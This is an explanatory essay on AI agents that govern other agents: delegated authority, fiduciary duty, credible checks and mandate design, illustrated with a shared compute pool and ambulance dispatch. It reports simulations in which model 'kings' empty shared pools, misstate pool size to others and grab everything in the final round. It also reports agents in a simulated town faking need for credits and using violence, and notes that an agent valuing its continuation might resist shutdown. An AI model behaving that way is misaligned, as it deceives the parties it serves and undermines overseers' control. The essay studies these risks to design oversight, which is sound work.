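# Delegated authority and fiduciary duties of AI agents that govern other agents

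## What a governing agent is and why its power needs limits

A governing agent is an AI system with power to allocate resources among other AI agents and to make rules that bind them. An AI agent is software that couples a language model with tools and runs in a loop of planning a step, taking it and observing the result. Companies already use such agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. When many agents draw on the same budget or the same computers, somebody has to decide how much each may use and what conduct is acceptable, and that job can go to another agent. Giving an agent this job raises questions that company law and trust law have long dealt with, chiefly who granted the power, whom it must serve and how to take it back.

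These questions are separate from alignment, the problem of making an AI system's objective match what people intend. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for letting affected groups decide how deployed agents run, places alignment in an "inner loop" of training and evaluation. Its "outer loop" covers who may operate an agent, for how long, at what scale, with whose money, and who the operator answers to. A governing agent could pass all of its vendor's alignment tests and still hold power that nobody clearly granted.

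### Routing work and governing it

Most agents that coordinate other agents are orchestrators, which assign tasks and collect the results. A help-desk router, for example, reads a ticket about a forgotten password and passes it to the agent that resets passwords. The router doesn't give that agent a budget or make rules that last beyond the ticket.

In an office building where each tenant has a heating agent, another agent might govern those agents by setting every tenant's monthly energy allowance, the price of exceeding it, and the range within which thermostats may move. Its decisions stay in force, and a larger allowance for one tenant leaves less for the rest. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) similarly describes buildings as societies of negotiating agents that act for occupants, owners, operators and regulators.

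A single product often performs both roles. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists task scheduling and the allocation of compute, memory and bandwidth as separate jobs of one orchestrator layer. In a loan-underwriting example from *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a planning unit assigns data extraction and credit scoring to worker agents, while a policy unit sets the constraints under which they work. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), an orchestrator splits a parent budget among its workers through subcontracts, so that their combined limits stay within the parent's. An orchestrator that does this has started to govern, whatever it is called. Its power is still limited, because it is dividing one job's budget among its workers. An agent with full governing power sets budgets and standing rules for agents that work for different people.

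Few organisations seem to have built the full form. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted firms in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and agent start-ups. They found that deliberate coordination among agents was rare as of mid-2026, and that the main exception was coding tools that launch their own worker agents. Routers typically made one hand-off, and often only one agent was active at a time. The sample was small and informal, and the field is changing quickly, but the rarity of these systems explains why so much of the evidence on governing agents comes from simulation and legal argument.

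### The shared pool and its parties

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, each run 11 agents. The 33 agents share a pool of 11,000 compute units that refills every midnight. One governing agent sets each agent's quota, the fees for use, and rules of conduct, such as a ban on reserving units they do not need. An equal split would give each agent about 333 units, or each firm about 3,667. Compute suits this kind of control because, as *Resourced Authority* points out, an operator can detect and measure its use and shut a user out.

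The firms have a reason to want a governor. Reid and colleagues describe a similar pool inside one organisation, a daily allowance of credits for an outside software service. No agent in the team gains by saving credits, so together they use up the allowance early and every task stalls, including the tasks of agents that used little. If each agent in the invented pool needs 500 units a day for its work, total demand is 16,500 units, and at a steady rate the pool is empty after 16 hours. Reid and colleagues do not expect voluntary restraint to fix this among competing organisations, since a firm that holds its agents back falls behind firms that don't. They suggest prices, quotas or rationing, enforced by the shared system.

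The principal is the person or body that grants the authority and can withdraw it, which here is the three firms acting together under an agreement. The governed population is the 33 agents and the firms they act for. The beneficiaries, whose interests the authority must serve, are the individual firms. Each firm therefore has three roles, and these conflict because the firms collectively want the pool to last the day but each would like a bigger share of it. If the agreement lets two firms outvote the third, A and B could instruct the governing agent to give C too little of the pool, and the agent would then obey its principal but fail one of its beneficiaries.

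In other settings the principal and the beneficiaries are different people. A landlord who pays to insulate a building may see none of the savings, which go to the tenants who pay the heating bills. Ghoroghi treats this "split incentive" as a bargaining problem in which each side knows things the other does not. The company that supplies the governing agent also has its own interests. If it sells the compute too, it earns more when the firms use up the pool and buy extra.

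### The principal-agent problem

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for what can go wrong when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal). The two parties' aims differ, the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does, and no set of instructions covers every case. The consequences include harm from the agent's choices and the expense of instructing and monitoring it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory and the common law of agency to AI systems.

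Some of the difficulty is hidden information, because the three firms cannot know before they appoint the governing agent how well it will handle a sudden rush of urgent jobs. After the appointment, they face hidden action. The meter may show that firm B's agents used 5,000 units on Tuesday, but not whether B had urgent work or whether the governing agent accepted inflated requests without checking them. Kolt adds that if people struggle to turn a goal into a measure before deployment, it will probably be hard to measure afterwards too.

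The governing agent also has discretion over how to carry out its instructions. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open which site to use, what to sell, which customers to target and how to market to them. An economist would call it an incomplete contract because it doesn't settle what the agent should do in every situation. "Keep the pool productive" is just as incomplete. If the governing agent reads it as "complete the most jobs", it may favour short jobs and cut the quota for long ones to zero. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that an optimising system will often push whatever its objective omits to an extreme value. The firms could write narrower instructions, but each one would take away some of the flexibility for which they appointed an agent.

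A governing agent is also in two such relationships. The firms rely on it to report how it used its power, and it relies on 33 other agents to report what they need. Those agents work for their own firms, and an agent whose task is to finish its firm's jobs has a reason to overstate its needs. If some do, the governing agent can apply its rules faithfully and still divide the pool badly.

### What changes when the agent is software

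Employers and clients manage human agents with pay, supervision, the threat of dismissal and the agents' concern for their reputations. Kolt argues that these tools work poorly on AI agents. A bonus or a fine works on someone who values money, but Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey as saying that "robots don't necessarily care about money." Disgrace doesn't deter a system that places no value on its reputation. Developers could perhaps train an agent to value its own funds, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. An agent trained to value its own continued operation might resist a shutdown.

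Incentives still affect the people around the agent. A vendor can lose customers, and some scholars whom Kolt cites think vendors could train their systems with that risk in mind. The case for limits also does not depend on agents being selfish, because many failures come from incompetence in unfamiliar situations, which a bonus would not fix. Kolt finds "only limited (though growing) evidence" that AI agents pursue self-interest, but the studies behind that judgement run from 2021 to early 2025, so it may already understate the evidence.

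Human supervision weakens when a governing agent makes decisions faster than people can review them. If the agent revises the quotas once a minute, it makes 1,440 decisions a day, and a person spending five minutes on each would need 120 hours to review them. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers under such a load come to trust the automated output too much, tire of repeated requests, and approve by reflex. The formal review continues but catches very little.

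Copies of an agent can also share its flaws, whereas thirty-three human employees would make different mistakes and some would notice the others'. If the governing agent runs on the same model as the thirty-three copies it governs, the same faulty estimate of how long a job takes could affect both the request for units and the decision to approve it. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The test did not measure errors in setting quotas, but it is a good reason to doubt that a second AI system provides an independent opinion.

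### Authority, duty and constitution

Delegated authority is power that an agent holds only because a principal granted it, and only within the terms of the grant. An agent's technical access can exceed that authority. For example, the governing agent may hold credentials that would let it cut firm C's quota to zero even though the grant forbids it to do so. The legal scholar Tamar Frankel, whom Kolt quotes, saw this gap as central to entrusted power, because the holder can use the power for more purposes than the grant allows.

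A fiduciary duty requires an agent to use the power it has been granted for the beneficiaries, and not for itself or a third party. The duty is valuable in cases that nobody foresaw, because it bars the agent from treating a gap in its instructions as permission to favour someone else. It has several parts, including loyalty and care. American agency law, as Kolt sets it out, applies to people, organisations and other bodies with legal capacity. Software currently has no legal capacity, so for a governing agent the duty is a standard of design and operation, and the people and firms behind the agent have to bear legal responsibility.

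A constitution is the set of higher rules that bind the governing agent and that it cannot change alone. Policies are the standing rules and allocations below the constitution that the agent applies from day to day. In the pool, Monday's quotas are policy, whether they come from a fixed formula or from a system like the learned tax planners that researchers have trained in simulated economies. A guaranteed minimum for every firm would belong in the constitution. Under Ghoroghi's stricter definition, constitutional rules bind every agent admitted to the system, control how lower rules change, are harder to amend than those lower rules, and are enforced by machinery separate from the agents they bind.

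"Constitution" also has another meaning in AI. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. This shapes one model's tendencies during training, whereas Ghoroghi's constitution restricts what many different agents can do while they run, whatever their tendencies. For buildings, he proposes a simulation of the building's physics that would block forbidden commands before they reach the equipment. This is a research agenda, not a tested system. Ghoroghi also concedes that the simulation can be wrong, for instance because of faulty sensors, and that somebody must audit it and offer a remedy when it wrongly blocks a command.

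### Four tests of a credible check

A check is credible enough for the firms to rely on only if it works without the governing agent's cooperation, has the information to find a breach, has the power to stop or reverse the breach, and acts in time. This is a working test, with no statute or technical standard behind it.

Each test addresses a weakness already described. Independence matters because an agent that reports on its own performance controls what the reader learns, and a checker built on the same model may share its faults. Information alone achieves little because, as Kolt notes, monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. Reid and colleagues therefore want human reviewers to have the authority to pause work, revoke access and roll back actions. On the need for time, Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that act so fast and irrevocably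 that people cannot intervene before the action is complete.

Suppose the governing agent wrongly moves 1,000 units a day from firm C to firm B. The table applies the tests to three checks the firms might have in place.

| Check | Independence | Information | Power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms meet weekly and read the governing agent's own summary | No | Only if the summary is complete | Yes, they can change the quotas | No, up to 7,000 units have moved |
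| A second AI agent reads the raw usage and quota records and alerts the firms | Doubtful if it runs on the same model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A meter at the data centre refuses any use beyond 11,000 units a day | Yes | No, the total has not changed | Only over the total | Immediate, but only for the total |

None of the three checks is credible against this breach. The meter would be an excellent check against an attempt to overdraw the pool, so the tests only make sense when applied to a named breach. The firms could repair the second check by building it on a different model and letting it freeze the quotas at an equal split until people have looked at the records. It would still have to act within the day, because compute that firm B has already used can't be returned, and afterwards the firms can only compensate C from a later day's pool.

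## Deciding whether one agent should hold the power

Before the three firms appoint a governing agent, they should compare it with other ways of running the shared pool. They could adopt a fixed formula, such as an equal split, and have the meter apply it. Their 33 agents could bargain with one another or vote on rules. A committee of people could set the quotas, though it would be slow. A governing agent is justified only if it does better than these alternatives after accounting for the burden of monitoring it.

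### What one governor can do better

A single governor sees every request at once. Suppose five of firm A's agents finish early on Tuesday, just as firm C takes on an urgent order. Under an equal split, A's unused units go to waste at midnight. If the agents bargained, C's agents would have to find out who had units to spare, and 33 agents make 528 possible pairs. One governor needs only 33 lines of communication and can move the units within seconds. It can also treat similar jobs alike, whereas separate bargains would favour whichever firm negotiates best.

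Some evidence for this comes from experiments with people. *Team Incentives and Leadership* (Drouvelis, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) compared teams that shared their output equally with teams whose leader decided who got what. Output was higher when the leader decided, whether or not the workers were equally productive, but the leaders' earnings differed widely from everyone else's. Part of the gain may have come from paying busy members more than idle ones, which would not carry over to agents that pay does not motivate. Researchers who trained AI planners in simulated economies have also reported welfare gains, though these simulations leave out much of what makes a governor hard to trust.

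### What one governor puts at risk

The same reach makes a mistake more harmful. If one of firm B's agents misjudges how long a job will take, B loses some time. If the governing agent misjudges it, all 33 agents get the wrong quota in the same minute, and there may be no second allocator whose figures could be used to catch the error.

Another danger is what economists call capture, where a regulator comes to serve the parties it regulates. Firm B might discover that the governing agent grants more units to requests that mention a deadline, and then mention one in every request. If B had to bargain with 32 partners instead, the same trick would have to work on many of them.

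Few people can contradict a governor that sets the quotas, writes the rules and judges who broke them. Splitting those powers among separate bodies reduces the danger but makes governing somewhat slower. How much the danger matters depends on what AI agents do when they hold power over a shared resource, and several simulations from 2026 provide some evidence on this.

### A ruler with a cap and without one

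*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses a simulation called SovSim, in which four agents, normally all running on the same model, share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each round, an ordinary agent takes a multiple of $3, up to $30. The remainder then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, so the agents can take $60 a round from a full pool without shrinking it. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses and the game ends. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left.

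Borah compared four versions of the game. In the simplest, four equal agents choose at the same time. In another, three workers choose first, then a "boss" sees what they took and what remains, and takes up to the same $30 limit. In a third, a "king" also moves last but may take everything that remains. In the final version, the king first tells the other three, called peasants, the size of the pool. The king may give a false figure, and the peasants know this.

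In one round of the king version, GPT-4o-mini played all four parts. The three peasants took $42 of the $120 pool between them, and the king took $72 of the remaining $78. The king earned $24 for the money it took and $1.50 for its quarter of the $6 left, or $25.50 in all. But $6 is below the threshold, so the pool collapsed. If the king had taken $18 instead, $60 would have remained and doubled back to $120, and the king would have earned $6 plus $15, or $21. Taking $72 therefore earned the king $4.50 more that round, but it lost the $231 it could have earned over the next 11 rounds if the peasants had carried on as before.

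The taker has a reason to take more in every round. Each extra dollar it takes adds about 33 cents to its payoff and reduces its share of the remainder by 25 cents, for a net gain of about 8 cents. Each of the other three agents loses 25 cents. An agent that looks only at the current round will therefore take as much as it can.

Borah ran each version five times with each of 11 models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

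| Model | Equal agents | Boss, capped at $30 | King, no cap | King who may misstate the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
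| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In total, the pool survived in 52 of 55 runs with equal agents, 36 with a boss, 15 with a king, and 7 with a king who could misstate the pool's size.

The GPT-5 results make the clearest case for a cap. With GPT-5 in every role, the pool survived every run under a boss and none under a king, where it lasted 3.8 rounds on average. The boss was no more restrained in character than the king, and took about $30, the most it could, in every round. The pool survived because the cap limited the boss to that amount and the workers took only about $9 each, which kept the total at $57, just under the sustainable $60.

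The same cap fails when the workers take more. In one of GPT-4o-mini's runs, the workers took $48 and the boss took $30, so the remaining $42 grew back only to $84. Four agents who each take their permitted $30 will empty a full pool in one round. Only a limit on the total, here half the pool, would have guaranteed that the pool survived. For the three firms too, a limit on what the governing agent may do protects the pool only if it is set to fit what everyone else may do.

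An uncapped ruler also leads the other agents to take more. Agents running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they might as well take the maximum. GPT-5 subordinates took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in about 8% of their choices under a boss and 64% under a king. Some of the damage came from the expectation of abuse. A governor's private intention to be fair would not prevent that damage, because the governed agents can see a cap but not an intention.

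Poor arithmetic didn't cause the collapses either. Borah gave six of the models separate questions about the game, and each identified the sustainable strategy as yielding more over several rounds at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered every question about how much it could safely take, then emptied the pool when it was king. Someone choosing a governing agent should watch it use power in a trial, because passing a written test on the rules is little evidence of how it will govern.

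In the runs Borah examined, even the best-behaved ruler, GPT-4o's king, went from taking roughly $15 in round 11 to about $75 in round 12, explaining that there was no future left to protect. An agent whose appointment is about to expire may be in a similar position, so any limit on it has to hold until the last day.

Across six models, kings given the option to lie reported a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, though their instructions had told them that the figure did not need to be true. The pool lasted 0.7 rounds less than under an ordinary king, a difference that could easily be chance, but the king took a larger share of what remained. This is a reason for the firms to read the meter themselves instead of relying on the governing agent's account of what is left.

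### How far SovSim applies to a governing agent

SovSim's king is a poor model of a steward. Its prompt includes a formula for its own payoff and no duty to anyone else, although it does not instruct the king to maximise that payoff. The king is a powerful claimant that moves last, but it does not fully govern, since it sets no quotas or rules for the peasants. This suggests that an agent that allocates a resource should have no claim on it. SovSim does not show whether a model told to serve the others would behave better.

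The scoring is also odd because the group does best by never touching the pool. Each agent earns $20 for the round if all four take the sustainable $15, and $30 if nobody takes anything. Leaving the pool untouched would be absurd if it were compute that firms had bought to use. Survival is a fair measure of restraint, but it reveals little about whether a governor divides a resource usefully.

Five runs per model is also a small sample, especially because Borah used a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word each time, and some sets of five runs came out the same to the dollar. Gemini-3.1-Flash's perfect score as king and its zero when it could misstate the pool may each be little more than one observation repeated. The comparison between boss and king is more reliable because the difference appears across models. In 30 matched pairs of runs from six models, the pool lasted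 longer under the boss in 22, equally long in seven and less long in one. It lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under the boss and 4.5 under the king. Replacing the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no real difference in the two models that Borah checked, so the models were probably not only imitating stories about kings. Vendors have since released stronger models, which need to be tested separately.

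The game copies an experiment with people in *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), which examined how much a last mover with extra power affects efficiency and fairness. The 280 participants played in groups of four. Some groups started with a common pool of $120 that members could take from. In the others, each member started with $30 and could pay into a common fund. The payoffs were equivalent, so a purely selfish player should have treated the two games alike. According to Borah, kings took $18.16 on average in the common-pool game and $0.63 in the other. People seem to have felt freer to take from a pool that belonged to everyone than from money that others had handed over.

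Borah finds that GPT-4o's king, which took $17.40 in the first round, came closest to the human king. This comparison is doubtful because it treats the human figure of $18.16 as everything the king took. If the corresponding $0.63 were also a total, those kings would have left nearly all of their own $30 in the fund, so both figures may be net of something. A larger difference is that Cox and colleagues had each group play only one round, so a human king had no later rounds to protect. The experiment can therefore show how people treat others when they have the power to take, but not whether they would run a pool down over time.

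### Agents that write their own laws

The main alternative to a single governor is for the agents to govern themselves. Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, surveys research on how different institutions manage shared resources and public goods, emphasising "polycentric" systems, which have many centres of decision. A central finding of her work is that communities can often look after a shared resource without a ruler by making their own rules and monitoring themselves. Equal agents also did well in SovSim, but they did not have to write rules or punish anyone.

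In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm gave five agents real legislative power in a simulation called GovSim-SelfGovern, where they share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. If it catches too few, it draws on its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. As in SovSim, the remaining stock doubles, up to a ceiling.

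After each harvest, the agents talk and may propose laws written as short Python programs. A law can cap catches, fine an agent, move resources between accounts or expel a member. The system first runs each law on a copy of the fishery and returns faulty ones for repair. The agents then read a summary with a preview of the law's effects and vote. A law that wins a majority runs in every later round, so the agents don't have to enforce it themselves.

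Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each, in three environments. In the abundant one, the lake can supply 50 units a round and the group needs 35. In the middle one, the ceiling falls until supply just matches need over the whole game. In the fatal one, the sustainable catch drops to 28 units, enough for only four agents. The main measure was whether the group reached round 12 with nobody starving. Expelled agents do not count as starved, so a group can succeed after expelling members.

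When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 groups that could make laws succeeded (75%), compared with 21 of 40 that could only talk (52.5%). The difference is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for running six such tests. In the middle environment, each kind of group succeeded in 5% of runs. Under fatal scarcity, groups that could make laws succeeded once in 40 runs, and groups that could only talk never did.

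The agents knew that expelling members would help, and they often drafted laws to do so, but then voted them down. Across the three environments, laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled made up about 17% of proposals, and fewer than 2% of them passed. Many of the drafts were also cruder than necessary. Of the 118 such laws proposed under fatal scarcity, 91 tried to remove two or more agents at once, and only one of those 91 passed. It targeted four agents, including its author, and three of the four voted for it.

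Rehm then changed one condition at a time under fatal scarcity. One of these changes is the closest thing to a direct test of a single ruler.

| Arrangement under fatal scarcity | Runs that reached round 12 with nobody starving |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0 of 40 |
| Laws by majority vote | 1 of 40 |
| One agent may enact laws alone | 6 of 40 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning switched on | 11 of 40 |
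| Majority vote, with 100 units in a common treasury | 11 of 40 |

A single ruler did somewhat better than an ordinary majority, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rehm points out that the comparison is also hard to interpret because the single ruler passed fewer laws, 3.3 per run, compared with 3.7 under majority vote and 10.6 when the voters reasoned at length. A single ruler that also reasoned at length might have done much better, or it might have expelled agents faster without any benefit. Rehm did not test a single ruler when fish were plentiful, which is the condition most like an ordinary working day.

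Groups with extended reasoning and groups with a treasury succeeded in different ways. All 11 successes with extended reasoning involved expelling members, while ten of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all five agents. A sustainable catch of 28 leaves five agents seven units short each round, and the treasury's 100 units can cover that shortfall for 14 rounds. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the treasury. A firm worried about how a governor will handle a shortage might gain more from building a reserve than from choosing a cleverer governor.

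The votes were not very stable. Rehm put one real law to the models again with small changes. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named the agent to be expelled, but 55% were when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview showed nobody leaving. Showing the voters the full code did not close the gap, and most who saw the deferred version described the removal in their own words. In another test, under fatal scarcity, 91% of votes favoured the voter's own removal when a sentence about duty to the community was included, compared with 2.5% when the sentence was about self-interest. Whoever writes the ballot would therefore hold a good deal of power in a supposedly leaderless group, and a vote among agents is weak evidence of what their firms would accept.

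### Ten agents in a simulated town

GovSim-SelfGovern lasts 12 rounds and has a narrow set of possible laws. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studies self-government over a longer period and with far more freedom. Ten agents live for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and live news and weather. They have lasting memories and over 120 software tools. Agents must earn credits to recharge their energy, and they die if it reaches zero. They can also steal, punch each other and burn down buildings, although the rules forbid it. At the town hall, they propose and vote on measures, which pass with 70% support and can amend the constitution, redistribute credits, or create and delete agents.

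The team ran five versions of the town with the same roles and rules. Four versions each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mix of those four models.

| Model driving the agents | Alive after 15 days | New constitutional articles | Violence | Deceptions confirmed from the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 32 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 12 | Extreme | 5 |
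| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 0 | Extreme | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0 | Low | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | 15 | Medium | 12 |

The Claude town gives mixed evidence for self-government. It had no recorded violence, theft or arson, and its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. But 98% of the votes were in favour, which Akkil and colleagues class as rubber-stamping. The agents also lied about money more than those in any other town, not counting 11 further deceptions that they had declared to be experiments. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent one, while the ledger showed a positive balance. A governing agent would face the same kind of overstated need.

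Good lawmaking does not explain which towns survived. All ten Gemini agents survived despite sustained violence and only moderate political activity, while the GPT-5-mini agents died without much violence and never voted. Every town had a town hall and none had a single ruler, so the study cannot show that voting helped or that a governor would have done worse. A hidden system agent, itself a language model, carried out every measure that passed, so the towns' self-government depended on a central administrator, though one that acted only on proposals.

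Other features of the design probably made conflict more likely. Agents had a need called "Influence", and their prompts listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, along with a note that violence was a crime. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to manufacture conflict, and the intelligence specialist had instructions to "take what you can". Each prompt named the model the agent ran on, which could have encouraged the agent to act as it expected that model to act. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models instead of each vendor's best and reported one representative run per town, though they found broadly similar outcomes in repeat runs. They do not present the results as a ranking of models, and the table is not a sound basis for choosing a governing agent.

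Agents tried to buy influence but rarely succeeded. In the Grok town alone, they made about 25 offers to trade for votes and five offers of a bribe, but only two traded votes and no completed bribes could be confirmed from the records of all five towns. Those offers had to win over many voters, whereas someone bribing a single governor needs to succeed with only one agent.

Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when surrounded by copies of themselves and 0.4% in the mixed town. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and they had particular roles, so the size of the difference is unreliable. Still, the finding is a good reason to test a governing agent together with the agents it will govern, since how it behaves alone may not predict how it behaves among them.

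### Which settings suit a single governor

These studies show that whether a single governor works better than self-government depends on the setting, and none shows that either is better overall. *Resourced Authority* lists conditions under which authority over deployed agents is suitable, and three of them apply here: the community has clear boundaries, the effects are reversible, and somebody can attest to the outcomes.

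The shared pool is well bounded. A list of its 33 agents and three firms fits on one page, and all three firms sign the agreement. The firms' customers are affected when a job is late and have no say, but they can complain to the firm they pay.

Its effects are mostly reversible. The pool refills at midnight no matter how badly the agents behave, so it cannot collapse permanently, which is how most of the kings' games ended. The firms can make up for a wrong quota from a later day's pool, but C cannot recover a contract it lost because a job was late. C should run jobs with that much at stake on compute it controls.

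Attestation is more mixed, because the meter records use but not urgency, so the firms cannot use it to prove that firm B's job was worth more than firm C's. They can safely let an agent move idle units to whoever is waiting, because the records would reveal a mistake. Asking the agent to judge whose work matters most is riskier, since there may be no record to check its answer against.

The experiments suggest further conditions. The governing agent should have no use for the units itself, and its supplier should not profit when the pool runs out. The limits should cover total use as well as the governing agent's own decisions. The firms need to be able to read the meter without going through the governing agent.

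The firms also need to settle in advance which agents go without. Each agent needs 500 units a day, so 11,000 units will fully supply only 22 of the 33. The pool is at least as short as Rehm's fatal fishery, but an agent that gets nothing one day is still there the next. The firms could agree that each agent works two days in three and let the governing agent arrange swaps, so that the firms decide how the shortage is shared and the governing agent only manages it.

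A trial could show whether the governing agent is worth using instead of a simple rotation. The firms could run a month of past requests through both, then compare how many jobs each would have finished and how long each firm would have waited. Past requests are an imperfect test, because the firms' agents will change what they ask for once they learn how the governing agent responds. The firms should therefore also do a short live run, with the rotation as the fallback. If the governing agent finishes only a few more jobs than the rotation, the gain may not cover the cost of supervising it, and the firms should keep the rotation.

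Suppose a city wants one agent to govern the software that requests ambulances for its hospitals, care homes and emergency line. It would set how many ambulances each service may call on and the rules for which patients can wait. The city has a strong reason to want this, because demand shifts quickly and a dispatcher who sees only one district may send an ambulance from the wrong side of town.

This setting meets none of the three conditions. The affected community includes anyone who falls ill in the city, even visitors, and most of them never agreed to anything. An extra ambulance tomorrow does not make up for one that arrives too late today. Records can show when an ambulance arrived, but seldom whether the patient would have lived had it come ten minutes sooner, so a slightly unfair rule could go unnoticed for years. An afternoon of bad decisions would also do more harm here than in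 the compute pool, where the firms could suspend the governor and wait for midnight.

The city could still use the agent for a narrower job. It might recommend where idle ambulances should wait, within zones drawn by the ambulance service, while human dispatchers decide which patients get an ambulance and which must wait. This keeps much of the benefit of seeing the whole city at once. A poor recommendation would still delay ambulances by minutes, but a dispatcher could overrule it.

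## Defining the authority that is granted

The three firms have narrowed the job. Their 33 agents will take turns to work, and a governing agent will arrange swaps when one firm has idle units and another has an urgent order. The firms still have to put that job in writing. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical account of agents that act for others, calls the written record a mandate. The principal creates it by an act of authorisation and can revoke it. It sets the agent's goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints.

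### Writing the grant

Suppose the firms reserve 500 units a day for urgent jobs and use the other 10,500 to supply 21 agents, seven from each firm. The grant could then list four powers.

| Power | Cap | Purpose | Forbidden even within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap working days between agents | Every firm keeps at least five agents working each day | Fill places that would stand idle | Taking a place from a firm that has not agreed |
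| Release units from the reserve | 500 units a day in total, 100 per job | Finish urgent jobs on time | Supplying a routine job |
| Change the fee for exceeding a quota | Once a week, by at most 10% | Discourage waste | Charging firms different rates for the same use |
| Suspend an agent that reserves units it does not need | 24 hours | Free units for others | Suspending more than two of one firm's agents at once |

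The agent has only the powers listed in the table, so it cannot sell spare units to a fourth company at any price. Each power also needs its own cap and purpose. The purpose prevents the agent from using the whole reserve on firm B's routine work, which the cap alone would allow. The cap keeps the amount from depending on the agent's own view of what is urgent. Dias Ferreira wants an agent to prefer the smallest action that does the job adequately, so a job that needs 60 units should get 60, even if the cap is higher.

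Most of these caps limit quantities that a meter or a log can count. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for controlling what agents may access, observes that it is easier to restrict the resources an agent can reach than everything it might do. The firms want both "no more than 500 units" and "do not favour firm B", but the first is therefore easier to enforce. The framework also allows conditional grants, such as an employee letting an email agent read her mailbox only from inside the company network. Similarly, the firms could allow releases from the reserve only while the meter is working. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agent systems, also proposes narrowing an agent's authority as its evidence gets weaker. The agent might release 100 units to a job with a documented deadline, but only 20 if the firm offers nothing beyond its own claim.

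The grant should end on a fixed date, say 90 days after the firms sign it. Unless they renew it, the pool then goes back to a plain rotation. The caps apply in full until midnight on the last day, to prevent a last-round grab like the one in Borah's simulation.

The firms also have to say who may give the agent orders. Dias Ferreira counts a message as an order only if it comes from an authenticated source with authority over the agent, tells the agent to do something, and calls for immediate action, and treats anything else as information. If firm B's scheduling software sends the message "release 300 units immediately", the governing agent should weigh it as a request from a party that wants more units. Even a genuine order can't enlarge the mandate. The principal has to amend the mandate by the same kind of act that created it. The firms might let any two of them give orders within the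 table but require all three to sign a change to it, so that A and B cannot remove C's minimum without C's consent. The supplier may need the power to shut the system down, but this does not entitle it to set quotas. *Accountable partial understanding* firmly rules out giving the agent any part in setting its own bounds.

A well-written grant can still go wrong when someone turns it into settings. Dias Ferreira describes translating the principal's words into the agent's goals, limits and priorities as one of the first places where delegation can fail. Before the grant takes effect, the firms could test the agent on a few dozen requests whose correct answers they have already agreed on, including one for 101 units.

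### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Agency law has long had to decide what an agent may do when its instructions don't cover a case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out three kinds of authority. The principal grants express actual authority openly. A court infers implied actual authority from the parties' conduct, the agent's position, custom, or what is reasonably incidental to the express grant. Ostensible authority, which American lawyers call apparent authority, depends on how things look to outsiders, and it can bind a principal who never gave the agent the power.

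*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates the first two with a courier example. The principal tells an agent to send a document overnight, spend up to $100, and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. One service charges $95 and the post office charges $75. Because the principal did not say which to use, the agent has implied authority to choose, and paying $95 for the more reliable service is probably reasonable. Spending $150 would exceed the agent's authority, and a human agent might have to repay the extra $50.

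The governing agent will find similar gaps in its grant. The grant lets it arrange swaps but does not mention reading the job queue or asking firm A whether it would give up a place. Both steps are incidental to arranging a swap. Cancelling a long job to make room for three short ones is not incidental, even if it would let more jobs finish.

Under American law, an agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands it to be. Riedl and Desai think that training has made language models better at filling in the missing parts of a request, but they warn that the right answer can change with circumstances. For example, an agent sent to buy groceries at the best price has a harder decision if bird flu has just raised the price of eggs. They mention a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

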